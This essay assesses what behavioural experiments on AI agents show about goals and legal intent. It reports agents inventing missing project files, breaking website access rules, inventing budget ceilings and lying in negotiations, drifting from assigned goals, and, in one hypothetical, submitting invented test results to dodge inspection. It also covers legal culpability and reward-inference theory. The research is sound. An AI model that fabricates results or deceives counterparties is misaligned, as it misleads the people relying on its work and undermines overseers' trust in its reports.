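# What Behavioural Experiments on AI Systems Can and Cannot Show About Agency and Intent

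## What is being claimed when an experiment is said to show that an AI has goals or intent?

In a behavioural experiment on an AI system, researchers put the system into a prepared situation and record what it does. This produces behavioural evidence, which comes only from what a system outputs or does under stated conditions. Researchers have used these experiments to study whether AI systems persist at a task despite obstacles, mislead the people they deal with, or resist shutdown. Legal scholars now cite the results in arguments about intent. Most of the systems run on language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so that it can take a series of actions towards a task.

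In one such experiment, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, gave coding agents a software project with eight groups of files. Each group depended on one value recorded in a single file, and the researchers deleted those files. Some agents stopped and reported that they could not proceed, while others found a way to carry on. In one trial, with all eight files missing, the agent got past this obstacle by writing eight replacements and continued with the job. Invented values do not make a working project, however, and when all eight files were missing, the median trial passed none of the 32 tests that a correct project would pass.

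It is tempting to call this goal persistence, which means continuing towards the same objective, by changed means if necessary, when obstacles appear. Even that description picks an objective. The agent's conduct did nothing for a project that worked and a good deal for a project that looked complete. Someone who says that the agent "had a goal" could be making any of five claims:

1. A claim about a rate: under these conditions, this system writes substitute files in a certain share of trials.
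2. A claim about a disposition: the system tends to do this sort of thing across settings, including settings that nobody has tried.
3. A claim about a mechanism: an internal process of a particular kind produced the behaviour, for instance a representation of the finished project that steered the choice of actions.
4. A claim about a mental state, that is, a belief, desire, intention or similar state of a mind: the system wanted the project finished and intended to replace the files.
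5. A claim about legal treatment: the law should treat the act as intended.

A single sentence can combine several of these claims. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critical review from the UK AI Security Institute, quotes a well-known abstract's claim that several models "recognize scheming as a viable strategy and readily engage in such behaviours". "Scheming" means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers do not want. A reader can check "engage" against a count of transcripts, but a count by itself cannot establish "recognize", because that word describes a state of mind. *Lessons from a Chimp* asks researchers to avoid language that attributes mental states to models when their evidence does not warrant it.

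### From a rate to a disposition

A claim about a rate needs fixed conditions, a scoring rule and enough trials. When every required value was withheld, Claude Opus reported the problem in all eight of its trials, Claude Fable in six of eight, Claude Sonnet in two of eight and Claude Haiku in one of eight. GPT-5 did not report it in any of its eight trials, nor did GLM-5.2 in any of its six. These samples are small. An agent that reports the problem 30% of the time will fail to report it at all in about one of every 17 sets of eight trials. Haiku's rate was similar, at 13.5%, in a separate block of 96 trials.

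Mohammadi and colleagues call the reporting rate a property of the model. That seems right for the four Claude models, because all four ran in the same harness (the software that carries out a model's actions and feeds back the results). GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 each ran in a different harness, so their reporting rates of zero might be due to the harness rather than the model.

A claim about a disposition covers runs that nobody has made, so it needs trials that vary the setting, and these can greatly change the conclusion. In *AgentHeal*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on thirteen models to answer questions from a web page, then blocked the page with a paywall, a dead link, a login wall or some other barrier. The set-up illustrates how an agent works. The model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's request. Here it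 described only the environment, the format and the available tools. The model then writes some reasoning and names an action, such as opening a page. The harness performs the action and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, for up to 60 steps. The reasoning that a model writes before its answer or action is called its chain of thought, and whether it describes the computation behind the action is disputed.

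Liu and colleagues counted prohibited conduct, such as disguising the agent's identity or ignoring a site's rules for automated visitors. On average, it occurred in 11.0% of episodes in an artificial web and 17.7% of episodes on recordings of real websites. The rate rose from 11.0% to 31.1% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but fell from 12.3% to 6.9% for Qwen-3.8-Flash-Next, so neither the rate nor the direction of the change generalised from one model to the other. The artificial and recorded sites also involved different tasks, so the comparison cannot show that realism caused the differences. Adding the access rules and a reporting checklist to the system prompt reduced DeepSeek's violation rate in the artificial web from 11.0% to 8.3%.

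Experiments can still establish dispositions, provided that the claim states its range and the trials cover that range. "Tends to break access rules on real sites when its instructions do not mention them" is a good disposition claim, and more useful than "tends to break rules". The same holds for good behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

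Dispositions also need to be distinguished from abilities. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish propensity, an agent's tendency to attempt an act, from capability, its ability to perform the act. A system might try to prevent its own shutdown without having access to the commands that would work, which is propensity without capability. Or it might disable a shutdown command only when a researcher instructs it to, which demonstrates the capability but provides little evidence about the propensity.

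Experiments often measure a mixture of what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. When no legitimate source existed, DeepSeek's agent honestly reported failure 68.4% of the time. This rose to 82.7% when its system prompt included the rules and checklist, so the model seems to have already been able to report honestly in many of the cases where it had not. Low scores are harder to interpret. When the artificial web contained a legitimate substitute source, Claude Haiku 5.5 found it in only 27.6% of cases. It could have searched poorly or been too ready to stop early, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

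### From a disposition to a mechanism

Even if an agent reliably wrote substitutes for missing files, in many projects and under many prompts, we still wouldn't know what goes on inside it. The eight new files could have come from a model that represents the finished project and selects actions that lead there, or from one that training left with a habit of creating any file that other files refer to, without representing an end state.

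In *Interrogating artificial agency*, the philosopher Hong Yu Wong separates two ways of studying whether something is an agent. The behavioural approach resembles the work of a field biologist who meets a new species and can only watch it and interact with it. The architectural approach resembles physiology, in that researchers ask what internal organisation the capacity to act requires and whether the system has it. A mechanism claim belongs to the architectural approach, so it needs evidence from inside the system, such as measurements of the model's internal activations, or changes to those activations that alter the behaviour in the predicted way. The claim must also specify the kind of mechanism, since every output comes from some internal process.

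Behaviour can be very regular and still leave open whether a system has goals or intent. In another part of their study, Mohammadi and colleagues renamed the functions in a widely used software library and asked seven families of models to update code that relied on it without seeing any files. In 66 of 70 trials, the models passed exactly the same 24 of 79 tests. The researchers treat this result as an observable limit of what the models have in common from training, and explicitly decline to make a claim about the internal mechanism behind it.

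### Agency, intention and consciousness

Inferring a mental state from a mechanism requires a theory of what mental states are, because the theory determines which mechanisms or patterns of behaviour would count as a belief or an intention. Theories disagree about this, some sharply.

Agency is the capacity to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard view explains action in terms of intention, though there also seem to be genuine agents that cannot act intentionally. Wong adds that the question of whether a system is an agent is often confused with whether a given piece of its behaviour is an action or something that merely happens to it. A person whose hand jerks up because of a magnetic pulse to the brain is still an agent, but the jerk is not an action, as raising a hand in greeting would be. Philosophers have mostly skipped the question of whether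 something is an agent because they were discussing healthy adults, but for AI systems that question comes first. Calling a system an "AI agent" does not answer it, because the engineering label only describes a model with tools, memory and a task.

Intention is narrower than agency. To intend an outcome is, roughly, to be set on bringing it about and to guide one's actions accordingly. Consciousness is subjective experience, meaning there is something it feels like to be in a given state.

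The intentional stance is the best-known way of talking about beliefs and desires without first settling what goes on inside a thing. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) sets it beside two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was designed to do. For example, one can predict that an alarm clock will ring at the set time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals given those beliefs. For example, one might predict that a chess computer will not take a knight, because it "knows" that it would then lose a rook.

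A person using the intentional stance can correctly predict what a coding agent will do by supposing that it wants to finish its task, without claiming that it actually wants anything. Dennett applies the stance even to thermostats, clams and lightning. But he also holds that if the stance reliably predicts a wide variety of a system's behaviour, the system is a believer in the fullest sense. For someone who accepts this, a broad enough claim about a system's dispositions comes close to a claim about its mental states. Someone who thinks that a belief is a specific internal state will also want evidence about the mechanism.

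A claim that an AI has goals or intent doesn't have to settle first whether the AI is conscious. Dennett, in a passage that appears in the philosopher Stephen Stich's essay *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), writes that some computers undeniably are intentional systems, whether or not any computer can be conscious. Some philosophers would object that a real intention needs a conscious subject, but that is a substantive theory of intention, and anyone who relies on it has to argue for it. Researchers can still ask whether a system settles on outcomes and steers towards them, and that question has an answer whether or not the system feels anything.

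### Intent in law

A claim that the law should treat an act as intended needs a legal rule and a reason for applying it, and further facts about the system supply neither. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay describe legal intent as "a normative tool for allocating responsibility in institutional settings". On their account, courts sometimes infer intent, concluding from evidence that the actor had a certain state of mind, and sometimes impute it, assigning that state of mind by legal rule whether or not the actor had it. Corporations have no minds of their own, but they can be convicted of crimes on the basis of imputed intent. So the legal claim does not simply build on the other four. It could be correct about a system that has no mental states, and the law might attach no intent to an act by a system that has real intentions.

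State of mind matters most in criminal law. Most crimes require mens rea, a culpable state of mind, which the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* sorts into four levels. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the Code is a template for legislatures. Some have enacted its terms, and the New Jersey Code of Criminal Justice's *General requirements of culpability* (2022) follows its wording closely. Suppose an engineer sets an AI agent to free up space on a company's server, and the agent erases a client's records.

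- She acts purposely if it is her conscious object that the agent should erase the records.
- She acts knowingly if she only wants the space, but is aware that the loss of the records is practically certain.
- She acts recklessly if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk to the records, in a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- She acts negligently if she is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it, and her failure to see it is a gross deviation from reasonable care.

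Under the Code, "intentionally" means purposely, so only the engineer who wants the records gone acts with intent. But Gervais and Nay note that in tort, the law of civil wrongs, knowing with substantial certainty that harm will follow can be enough for intent.

The Code uses the words "conscious" and "consciously" in these definitions, so a sceptic has some grounds for arguing that purpose and recklessness, at least, require conscious experience. Negligence requires no awareness of the risk. Gervais and Nay read criminal law as requiring evidence that supports placing conduct in a culpability category, not a finding about what the defendant experienced. The two readings rarely lead to different results for human defendants, but they could for a machine.

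Intent in this sense is always about something in particular. The teaching site LawShelf gives the example of a woman who bombs a plane carrying one hundred people, killing them all, though she wants only two of them dead. By the same act, she kills those two purposely and the other ninety-eight knowingly. Likewise, for the agent that wrote eight files, evidence of an intent to complete the project would not show an intent to deceive whoever received the result.

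The Code's definitions also all concern what "a person" does, a term that covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations. In the example, the person is the engineer. She is the agent's principal if she runs it on her own behalf. If she runs it for her employer, the firm may be the principal and be liable for the loss as well. Her guilt depends on whether she wanted, foresaw, risked or failed to notice what the agent did to the records.

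## What did experiments designed for legal argument find?

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to support their account of legal intent. Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics published them in May 2026 in the white paper *The Phantom Agent*. When courts infer that a person acted on purpose, they often rely on signs such as persistence and changes of strategy in response to obstacles. Gervais and Nay tested whether AI agents show the same signs.

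In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, an article from the law firm Jones Walker, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) recommend using the paper's five factors for artificial intent, which include goal persistence, to organise claims and defences. They warn that the factors are not an established test, but they don't discuss the experiments behind them.

### Fifty attempts to build a server

In the first experiment, Gervais and Nay told an AI agent to create a working REST API server (a program that answers requests from other programs over the web) with authentication (a check on who is making the request). As the agent worked, the test environment introduced failures: missing software libraries, file permission errors, conflicts over the network port the server needed, and a corrupted configuration. The order and severity of the failures varied at random across 50 trials. Gervais and Nay defined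 five measures but give an exact figure for only one.

| Measure | What it counts | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy diversity | Distinct approaches per trial | No figure; the agent usually changed its approach instead of repeating a failed command |
| Recovery success rate | Trials that achieved the original objective | No figures; highest in the most severe condition |
| Persistence index | Attempts before giving up, relative to the opportunities available | No figure |
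| Obstacle acknowledgement | How often the agent mentioned an earlier failure when changing its plan | "In many instances" |
| Goal drift rate | Trials in which the agent switched to a related but different objective | 0 of 50 |

Gervais and Nay put most weight on the zero figure. They write that even when the agent gave up, it named the constraint that had stopped it and did not substitute an easier task.

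How much does zero in 50 rule out? If the agent drifts with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no drift in 50 trials is (1 − p)^50. The largest p that still gives this result at least 5% of the time comes from:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

So the result is compatible with a true drift rate of up to about 5.8% (a one-sided 95% bound). The bound is looser for any single level of severity. The paper doesn't report how many trials each level had, but if one had a dozen, zero drift at that level would be compatible with a rate of up to 22%.

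The finding of zero drift also depends on what counts as drift. In several trials where the agent gave up, it had written code that Gervais and Nay describe as complete and ready for production, although the code could not run in the sabotaged environment. They count this as loyalty to the original objective. But the agent was told to create a functioning server, and a stricter scorer might say that it had switched to producing code for one. The same problem applies to the agents that wrote substitutes for missing project files.

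The most surprising result was that the agent completed the task most often under "extreme" conditions, with all four kinds of failure active. Gervais and Nay suggest that small fixes were useless there, so the agent abandoned the failing tools and started over, for instance by switching programming languages or writing cryptographic functions by hand. They may be right, but without completion rates or trial counts for each condition, chance could also explain the result. If the lowest and highest failure levels each had a dozen trials and a true completion rate of 70%, their completion counts would still differ by two or more about half the time.

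It is also unclear how many of the four failures the agent encountered. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected faults into the tools of four agents and checked whether each fault took effect. In 118 of 2,100 runs, the fault had no effect because the agent never made the call that would have triggered it. An agent that drops a broken toolchain early might likewise avoid the remaining failures, which would make the "extreme" condition easier than it sounds.

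Timing matters too. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted false information in agents' tool results and looked at 44 runs in which the agent relied on it and contradicting evidence appeared at some point. The evidence arrived before the agent first used the affected information in only 17 of these runs, so only those 17 could show an agent relying on an error despite already having evidence against it. By the same reasoning, a new approach is a response to an obstacle only if the agent had already run into it.

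### Persistence or following instructions?

Even a drift rate known to be exactly zero would be little evidence of whether the agent had a goal of its own, because the goal came from the prompt and nothing in the environment pulled the agent towards a different one. A system that simply follows its instructions would also score zero.

A fairly simple script would also produce the zero. It could try to build the server in one language, then in a second, then with built-in tools only, and print an error message when its list ran out. It would never drift or repeat a failed command, and it would log every obstacle. To show that the agent's persistence differs from the script's, the experiment needed a control condition, a comparison run that differs in one respect and so can rule out another explanation, but Gervais and Nay describe none. The agent's improvised solutions are better evidence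 of a difference than the zero, since a script can only use approaches that somebody wrote into it, but they are mainly evidence of capability.

A more demanding test gives the agent some reason to change course. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage portfolios in a simulated stock market. The system prompt assigned one goal, such as maximising profit, while emails and news articles pressured the agent to pursue a conflicting one, such as cutting emissions, without instructing it to switch. Each agent also did a baseline run without the pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into stocks that served its assigned goal in the baseline and 60% under pressure had a drift score of 0.2.

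All four models drifted, with scores ranging from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and the prompt was plainly worded. Describing the goal as the agent's "one and only" and instructing it to ignore the alternative reduced drift significantly, so persistence depended partly on how forceful the instruction was. Arike and colleagues make no claims about the agents' internal states.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift under the same kind of pressure in later models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they replaced the goal in the system prompt partway through a run, the GPT and Gemini models immediately pursued the new goal, which suggests that their earlier persistence had depended on the instruction. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal. These models may have adopted that goal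 as their own, or they may equally have been continuing the pattern of their earlier trades. Gervais and Nay never changed the instruction, so their 50 trials can't distinguish between these explanations.

They also treat the near absence of repeated commands as a sign that the agents were acting deliberately, because courts distinguish people who adjust from people who blindly carry on. Results from Kaynar and colleagues cast doubt on this. When a fault persisted, agents that repeated the visibly failing call at most once went on to fabricate an answer in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for agents that repeated it three or more times. Many of the agents that moved on had apparently not noticed anything wrong.

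The kind of fault mattered more than the model. After a permission error, agents failed honestly in 78.1% of runs and fabricated in 15.3%. They fabricated in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned plausible but incomplete data. Most of the failures in the server experiment, such as a missing library or an occupied port, normally produce an error message. This may be a large part of why the agent reported its obstacles candidly.

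### One hundred licence negotiations

In the second experiment, Gervais and Nay had two AI agents negotiate a software licence. They instructed the buyer to minimise cost, maximise flexibility and secure access to the source code, and the seller to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither agent had a contract template or a negotiation playbook. All 100 sessions ended in agreement, typically within half the permitted number of exchanges, and the agents wrote contract terms that nobody had specified.

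They also opened with high anchors, made up budget ceilings and asserted cost constraints, none of which they had been prompted to do. Gervais and Nay call this "consistent use of strategic misrepresentation" but don't report how many sessions it occurred in.

The uniform agreement they present as evidence of structured strategic behaviour is quite ordinary. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of the same model bargain with each other over groceries, with price limits that always left room for a deal. Five models reached a deal in 97.5% to 100% of trials, but they often bargained poorly. When only one side knew the other's limit, the informed side got the smaller share of the gains, contrary to what standard game theory predicts. Reliable agreement is therefore weak evidence of skilled strategy. The licence experiment also lacks scripted counterparties,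 which would help to separate general bargaining behaviour from quirks of a model negotiating with itself. Miceli-Barone and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own study.

The paper gives too little support for the word "misrepresentation." A buyer who says her budget is $50,000 misrepresents it if the real figure is higher, and lies if she believes it is higher. As far as the paper shows, the buyer agent had no budget, only an instruction to keep costs down. It may have internally represented itself as free to spend more and claimed a limit to gain leverage. Or it may have been playing a corporate buyer and filled in a budget as it might have filled in a company name. Gervais and Nay did not test which of these happened.

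Miceli-Barone and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving each agent a true price limit, so they could compare what it said with the real figure. In one trial, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one, for a product that cost a few dollars. Another language model scored honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against the agent's own interest), with 1 meaning misleading but technically true. When one side knew both limits, its average honesty score was between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model. A second judge model found outright lies more often.

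This shows that agents make claims that conflict with information in their own prompts. It does not show that the agents hold beliefs contrary to those claims, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues ask readers to take words such as "lying" and "believing" as metaphors.

*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of 1,532 test cases, adds another control by pairing a neutral version of each case with one that adds an inducement, such as pressure or incentive. The cases also include explicit task facts, which help to separate deception from error. All nine models tested deceived more when there was an inducement. In the licence experiment, both agents had competitive mandates in every session, so it is impossible to tell how much of the invention was due to those mandates.

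There is good evidence that agents invent things in negotiations. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models made up claims about their best alternative to a deal. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding against each other had deception rates above 84% even when their prompts did not mention deception.

Gervais and Nay go further and call misrepresentation "a predictable byproduct of autonomous strategic optimization". *Used Car Salesbots?* provides some support for this. Training a small model purely to earn more made it less honest, although nothing in the training rewarded deception. "Optimization" seems the wrong word for models without such training, because their misleading claims did not get them better prices.

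### Who designed and scored the tests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, generated the experimental set-up, ran both experiments and carried out the preliminary evaluation "with minimal human steering". Gervais and Nay present this as another example of AI autonomy. Because an AI did this work, readers also need to know how people checked it, but the paper describes no such check.

Checking matters because several of the measures require a person or a model to judge whether a trial showed a new strategy, an acknowledged obstacle or a changed objective. When Kaynar and colleagues asked two language models to sort 216 runs into behavioural categories of this kind, the models agreed on only 67%. They agreed on 94% when comparing the agent's final answer with a known correct one.

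The white paper does not name the model it tested. If it was a Claude model, models from one family designed the test, took it and gave the first grades. A separate post that does name models, *AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective* (Nay, 2026), reports that the average "intentionality score" of Anthropic's models rose from 7.39 for Claude 3 Haiku to 9.48 for Claude Opus 4.6. Domain experts assigned these scores for autonomy, goal persistence and similar behaviour. The white paper does not report the scores, and they don't show which model built the servers. A more capable model could also score higher without being any closer to having intentions.

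Nay wrote that post as founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which he says is building the legal infrastructure for an economy run largely by AI agents. The company also has its own law firm, and in July 2026 it raised $120 million at a $1.2 billion valuation, as Dina reported in *Norm Ai raises $120M at a $1.2B valuation* (2026). The paper doesn't include transcripts or data, and Nay's commercial interest is a good reason to want both, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

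### Which conclusions hold up

Gervais and Nay write that their controlled settings do not represent all AI systems or deployments, that their tests cover only selected dimensions of autonomy and persistence, and that their results do not establish moral agency, consciousness or legal personhood. They also say the server experiment does not establish that the agent "desired" the outcome. They conclude that AI systems can generate behaviour that matches the signs courts look for: persistence, adaptive strategy, initiative within a delegated mandate and structured pursuit of objectives. They therefore argue that courts should not dismiss such behaviour in machines when they rely on it in people.

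The factual part of that conclusion is modest and mostly right. But a script could produce some of the same signs, so matching them shows little. The paper later uses stronger wording, calling the invented budget ceilings "strategic deception", which the experiment did not establish.

The experiments do show that the agents did things their prompts had not specified. They changed programming languages, wrote cryptographic code by hand and invented financial constraints. One sound example is enough to show that something can happen, so the missing rates and controls do little to weaken this finding. The other negotiation studies also found similar inventions.

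A deployer could learn this about its own system by testing it before release. Claude Code built and ran both experiments with little help, which suggests that such tests need not be expensive. Gervais and Nay draw on this point when they discuss recklessness and the liability of principals. The deployer would have to test the particular model, prompt and tools it planned to use, because behaviour varied so much between models in the stock-trading simulations. But it would not have to find out what the agent believed, since a seller who gives a discount because of an invented budget ceiling loses the same amount whether or not the agent had any belief about the budget.

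## Why does the same behaviour fit different goals and beliefs?

Missing controls caused some of the ambiguity in the server and negotiation experiments, and better experiments could remove it. But some would remain even if researchers could watch a system in every possible situation. This is underdetermination, where the same evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well.

The formal argument comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes the problem using three terms. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation, so it contains everything that behaviour could reveal. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the agent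 values it. A planner is whatever turns the reward function into a policy, including any biases and mistakes. An explanation pairs a planner with a reward function, and it fits if the two together produce the observed policy.

Take a system that only ever chooses between A and B, and always picks A. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of A | Value of B | What the planner does |
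|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Picks the option with the highest value |
| Minimiser | 0 | 1 | Picks the option with the lowest value |
| Fixed rule | 0 | 0 | Picks A whatever the values are |

A system that always picks A could be a maximiser that values A, a minimiser that values B and acts against its own values, or a fixed rule with no preference. A programmer could build the minimiser by putting a minus sign in the wrong place. Watching the system pick A more times wouldn't help distinguish these explanations, because all three predict A every time.

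### Rebuilding the three explanations for any policy

The same construction works however many situations and actions there are. Write π(s) for the action that the policy takes in situation s, and define a reward function that gives 1 to that action and 0 to every other:

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

Suppose we assign rewards so that the action the policy chooses always has the highest reward. A planner that always takes the action with the highest reward will reproduce the policy exactly. If we reverse the sign of every reward, a planner that always takes the action with the lowest reward will do the same. We can also set every reward to zero and use a planner that ignores rewards and follows the policy as a fixed rule.

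The coding agent that wrote eight substitute files could have been maximising what it valued, in which case it valued writing each file at the moment it wrote it. It could also have been minimising what it valued, in which case it valued doing anything else, or following a fixed rule and valuing nothing.

The fixed-rule planner ignores rewards, so we can also pair it with any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For example, someone could claim that the coding agent valued honesty above everything else but had a planner that turned this into invented files. That claim is implausible, but the behaviour alone doesn't refute it.

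### Why not choose the simplest explanation?

These explanations look contrived, and scientists normally deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, for example, and a scientist draws the smooth one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work for planners and rewards. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has four steps:

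1. Anyone who has an explanation that fits can recover the policy by running the planner on the reward function. So no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three contrived explanations. They are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function turns any explanation into another that fits equally well, again for a few extra lines. So simplicity can't distinguish what an agent wants from the exact opposite.
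4. The explanation that people would consider reasonable is probably more complex than the contrived ones. For a human, it has to specify which choices were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. For instance, irrelevant numbers can change what people will pay for goods, and the explanation must say by how much, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The first three steps apply to any policy, if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture about people, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person over time.

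The fourth step may not hold for every AI system. The shortest program that reproduces a chess computer's moves would probably contain a search procedure and the conditions for winning, which look a lot like a planner and a goal. But someone could still call the whole program, including the search, a fixed rule with no values. We might therefore be able to use simplicity to identify which program produces the moves, but not which part of it, if any, counts as a goal.

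### What if the agent is perfectly rational?

Even if we rule out strange planners by assuming that the agent acts optimally, a large set of reward functions can make the same policy optimal, as Ng and Russell (2000) found in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A reward of zero everywhere is always in this set, because it makes every action equally good.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's condition for environments with finitely many situations. If R lists the reward for each situation, the policy π is optimal exactly when this holds for every action a:

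(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between situations under the policy and under action a. I is the identity matrix, and the discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each situation if it follows its policy. So the condition requires that the agent can never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy. Usually a whole region of reward functions satisfies these inequalities.

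Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value square y somewhat less and pass through y whenever this doesn't lengthen the trip. The researcher can separate these explanations by moving the walls so that y is close and x is far away. But doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, changes no choice in any environment, so moving the walls cannot reveal such differences.

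Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with infinite data. They call this partial identifiability, because the data narrow down the reward function without fixing it. One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds the following to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′:

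γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ can be any function that gives each situation a number, as long as it is zero where a task ends. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for an amount set by the starting point, so the best actions stay the same. For example, if we ignore discounting, rewarding an agent for each step towards an exit and penalising it equally for each step back would not change its best route. An agent that values progress for its own sake can therefore behave exactly like one that values only finishing.

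An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about what it values than a perfect one. A perfect maximiser's choices show only which option it values more. If an agent errs more often when two options are close in value, the frequency of its errors also shows how large the difference is. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for agents that err in this way, the remaining ambiguity does not prevent us from finding the best policy in the same environment.

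Inferring the wrong goal from an agent's behaviour can do a lot of harm when the environment changes. Suppose two agents can each either submit work with invented test results or admit failure, which is worth 0.5 to them. An inspector checks half of all submissions. The first agent doesn't care about inspection and values every submission at 1. The second wants to avoid detection and values an unchecked submission at 2 and a checked one at 0, which also averages 1. Both agents submit the invented results, and their behaviour will stay the same as long as the inspector checks half of submissions. If the inspector starts to check everything, the second agent will admit failure, and the first will keep submitting invented results.

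Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever an action has different effects in a new environment, behaviour in the old one places essentially no constraint on the action's expected reward in the new one. This matters for anyone who tests an AI system in a simulation and then deploys it. The theorem assumes that rewards depend on what an action leads to, as in the inspection example. It shows that some reward function would fit the old behaviour and mispredict the new, but not that such a reward function is likely.

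These results assume that we have the right planner. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that a slightly wrong planner can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. A tiny error about the discount factor, or about how the environment responds to actions, can be enough. These are also worst cases, and one of the proofs depends on rewards very close to zero, which Skalse and Abate acknowledge may be unlikely.

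Researchers have begun to use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the rewards implicit in trained language models. *Learning from Failures* (2025) reports that different rewards can still fit the same behaviour, but that giving extra weight to examples the inferred reward gets wrong can reduce this ambiguity.

### An act reveals a desire only given a belief

The arguments so far assume that the agent knows its environment. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a pizza delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as its destination, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. Someone who saw only the landing and assumed the map was correct would conclude that the drone was aiming for the highway, while someone who knew its goal was to deliver the pizza would conclude that its map was wrong. To infer either the goal or the belief from the behaviour, we need to know the other.

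The same problem affects goal persistence. Suppose each attempt at a task costs an agent 1 unit. If it gives an attempt probability p of succeeding, and values success at V, another attempt is worthwhile when:

p × V > 1

An agent with p = 0.05 and V = 40 will try again, because the product is 2. An agent with p = 0.8 and V = 2.5 will also try again, because its product is the same. The first agent wants the outcome much more than the second does, but expects to fail. A researcher who sees only the retry learns about the product, and can't tell how much the agent wants the outcome without knowing how likely it thinks success is.

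Beliefs and desires can also combine in more complicated ways. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a character who takes a long route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding the temptation of a donut shop on the shorter route, or she may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. In the paper's model, the long route is good evidence that she likes noodles if she firmly believed the noodle shop was open, but otherwise it gives no information about how much she likes them.

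Deception is especially hard to identify because it involves both a belief and a goal. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. They argue that the relevant beliefs and goals of current language models are difficult to establish and may even be underdetermined. For example, a prompt sometimes seems to change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts the model's answer elsewhere may still be honest.

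### Assumptions that make inference possible

People infer each other's goals and beliefs all the time, and their conclusions often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone.

Different assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same behaviour. In another example from Evans and colleagues, a character eats at a donut shop twice and at the vegetarian café once. A model that ignores temptation infers that he prefers donuts, while a model that allows for it gives a 59% probability that he prefers the café. People also took temptation into account. In an experiment, 120 people who had seen a character choose the café on earlier occasions gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved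 giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

We have decent grounds for making such assumptions about other people, because they resemble us and we know from experience what it is like to want to resist a donut and fail. These grounds are weaker for a language model. It learned from human text, so it might reproduce human patterns of choice without planning as a human does.

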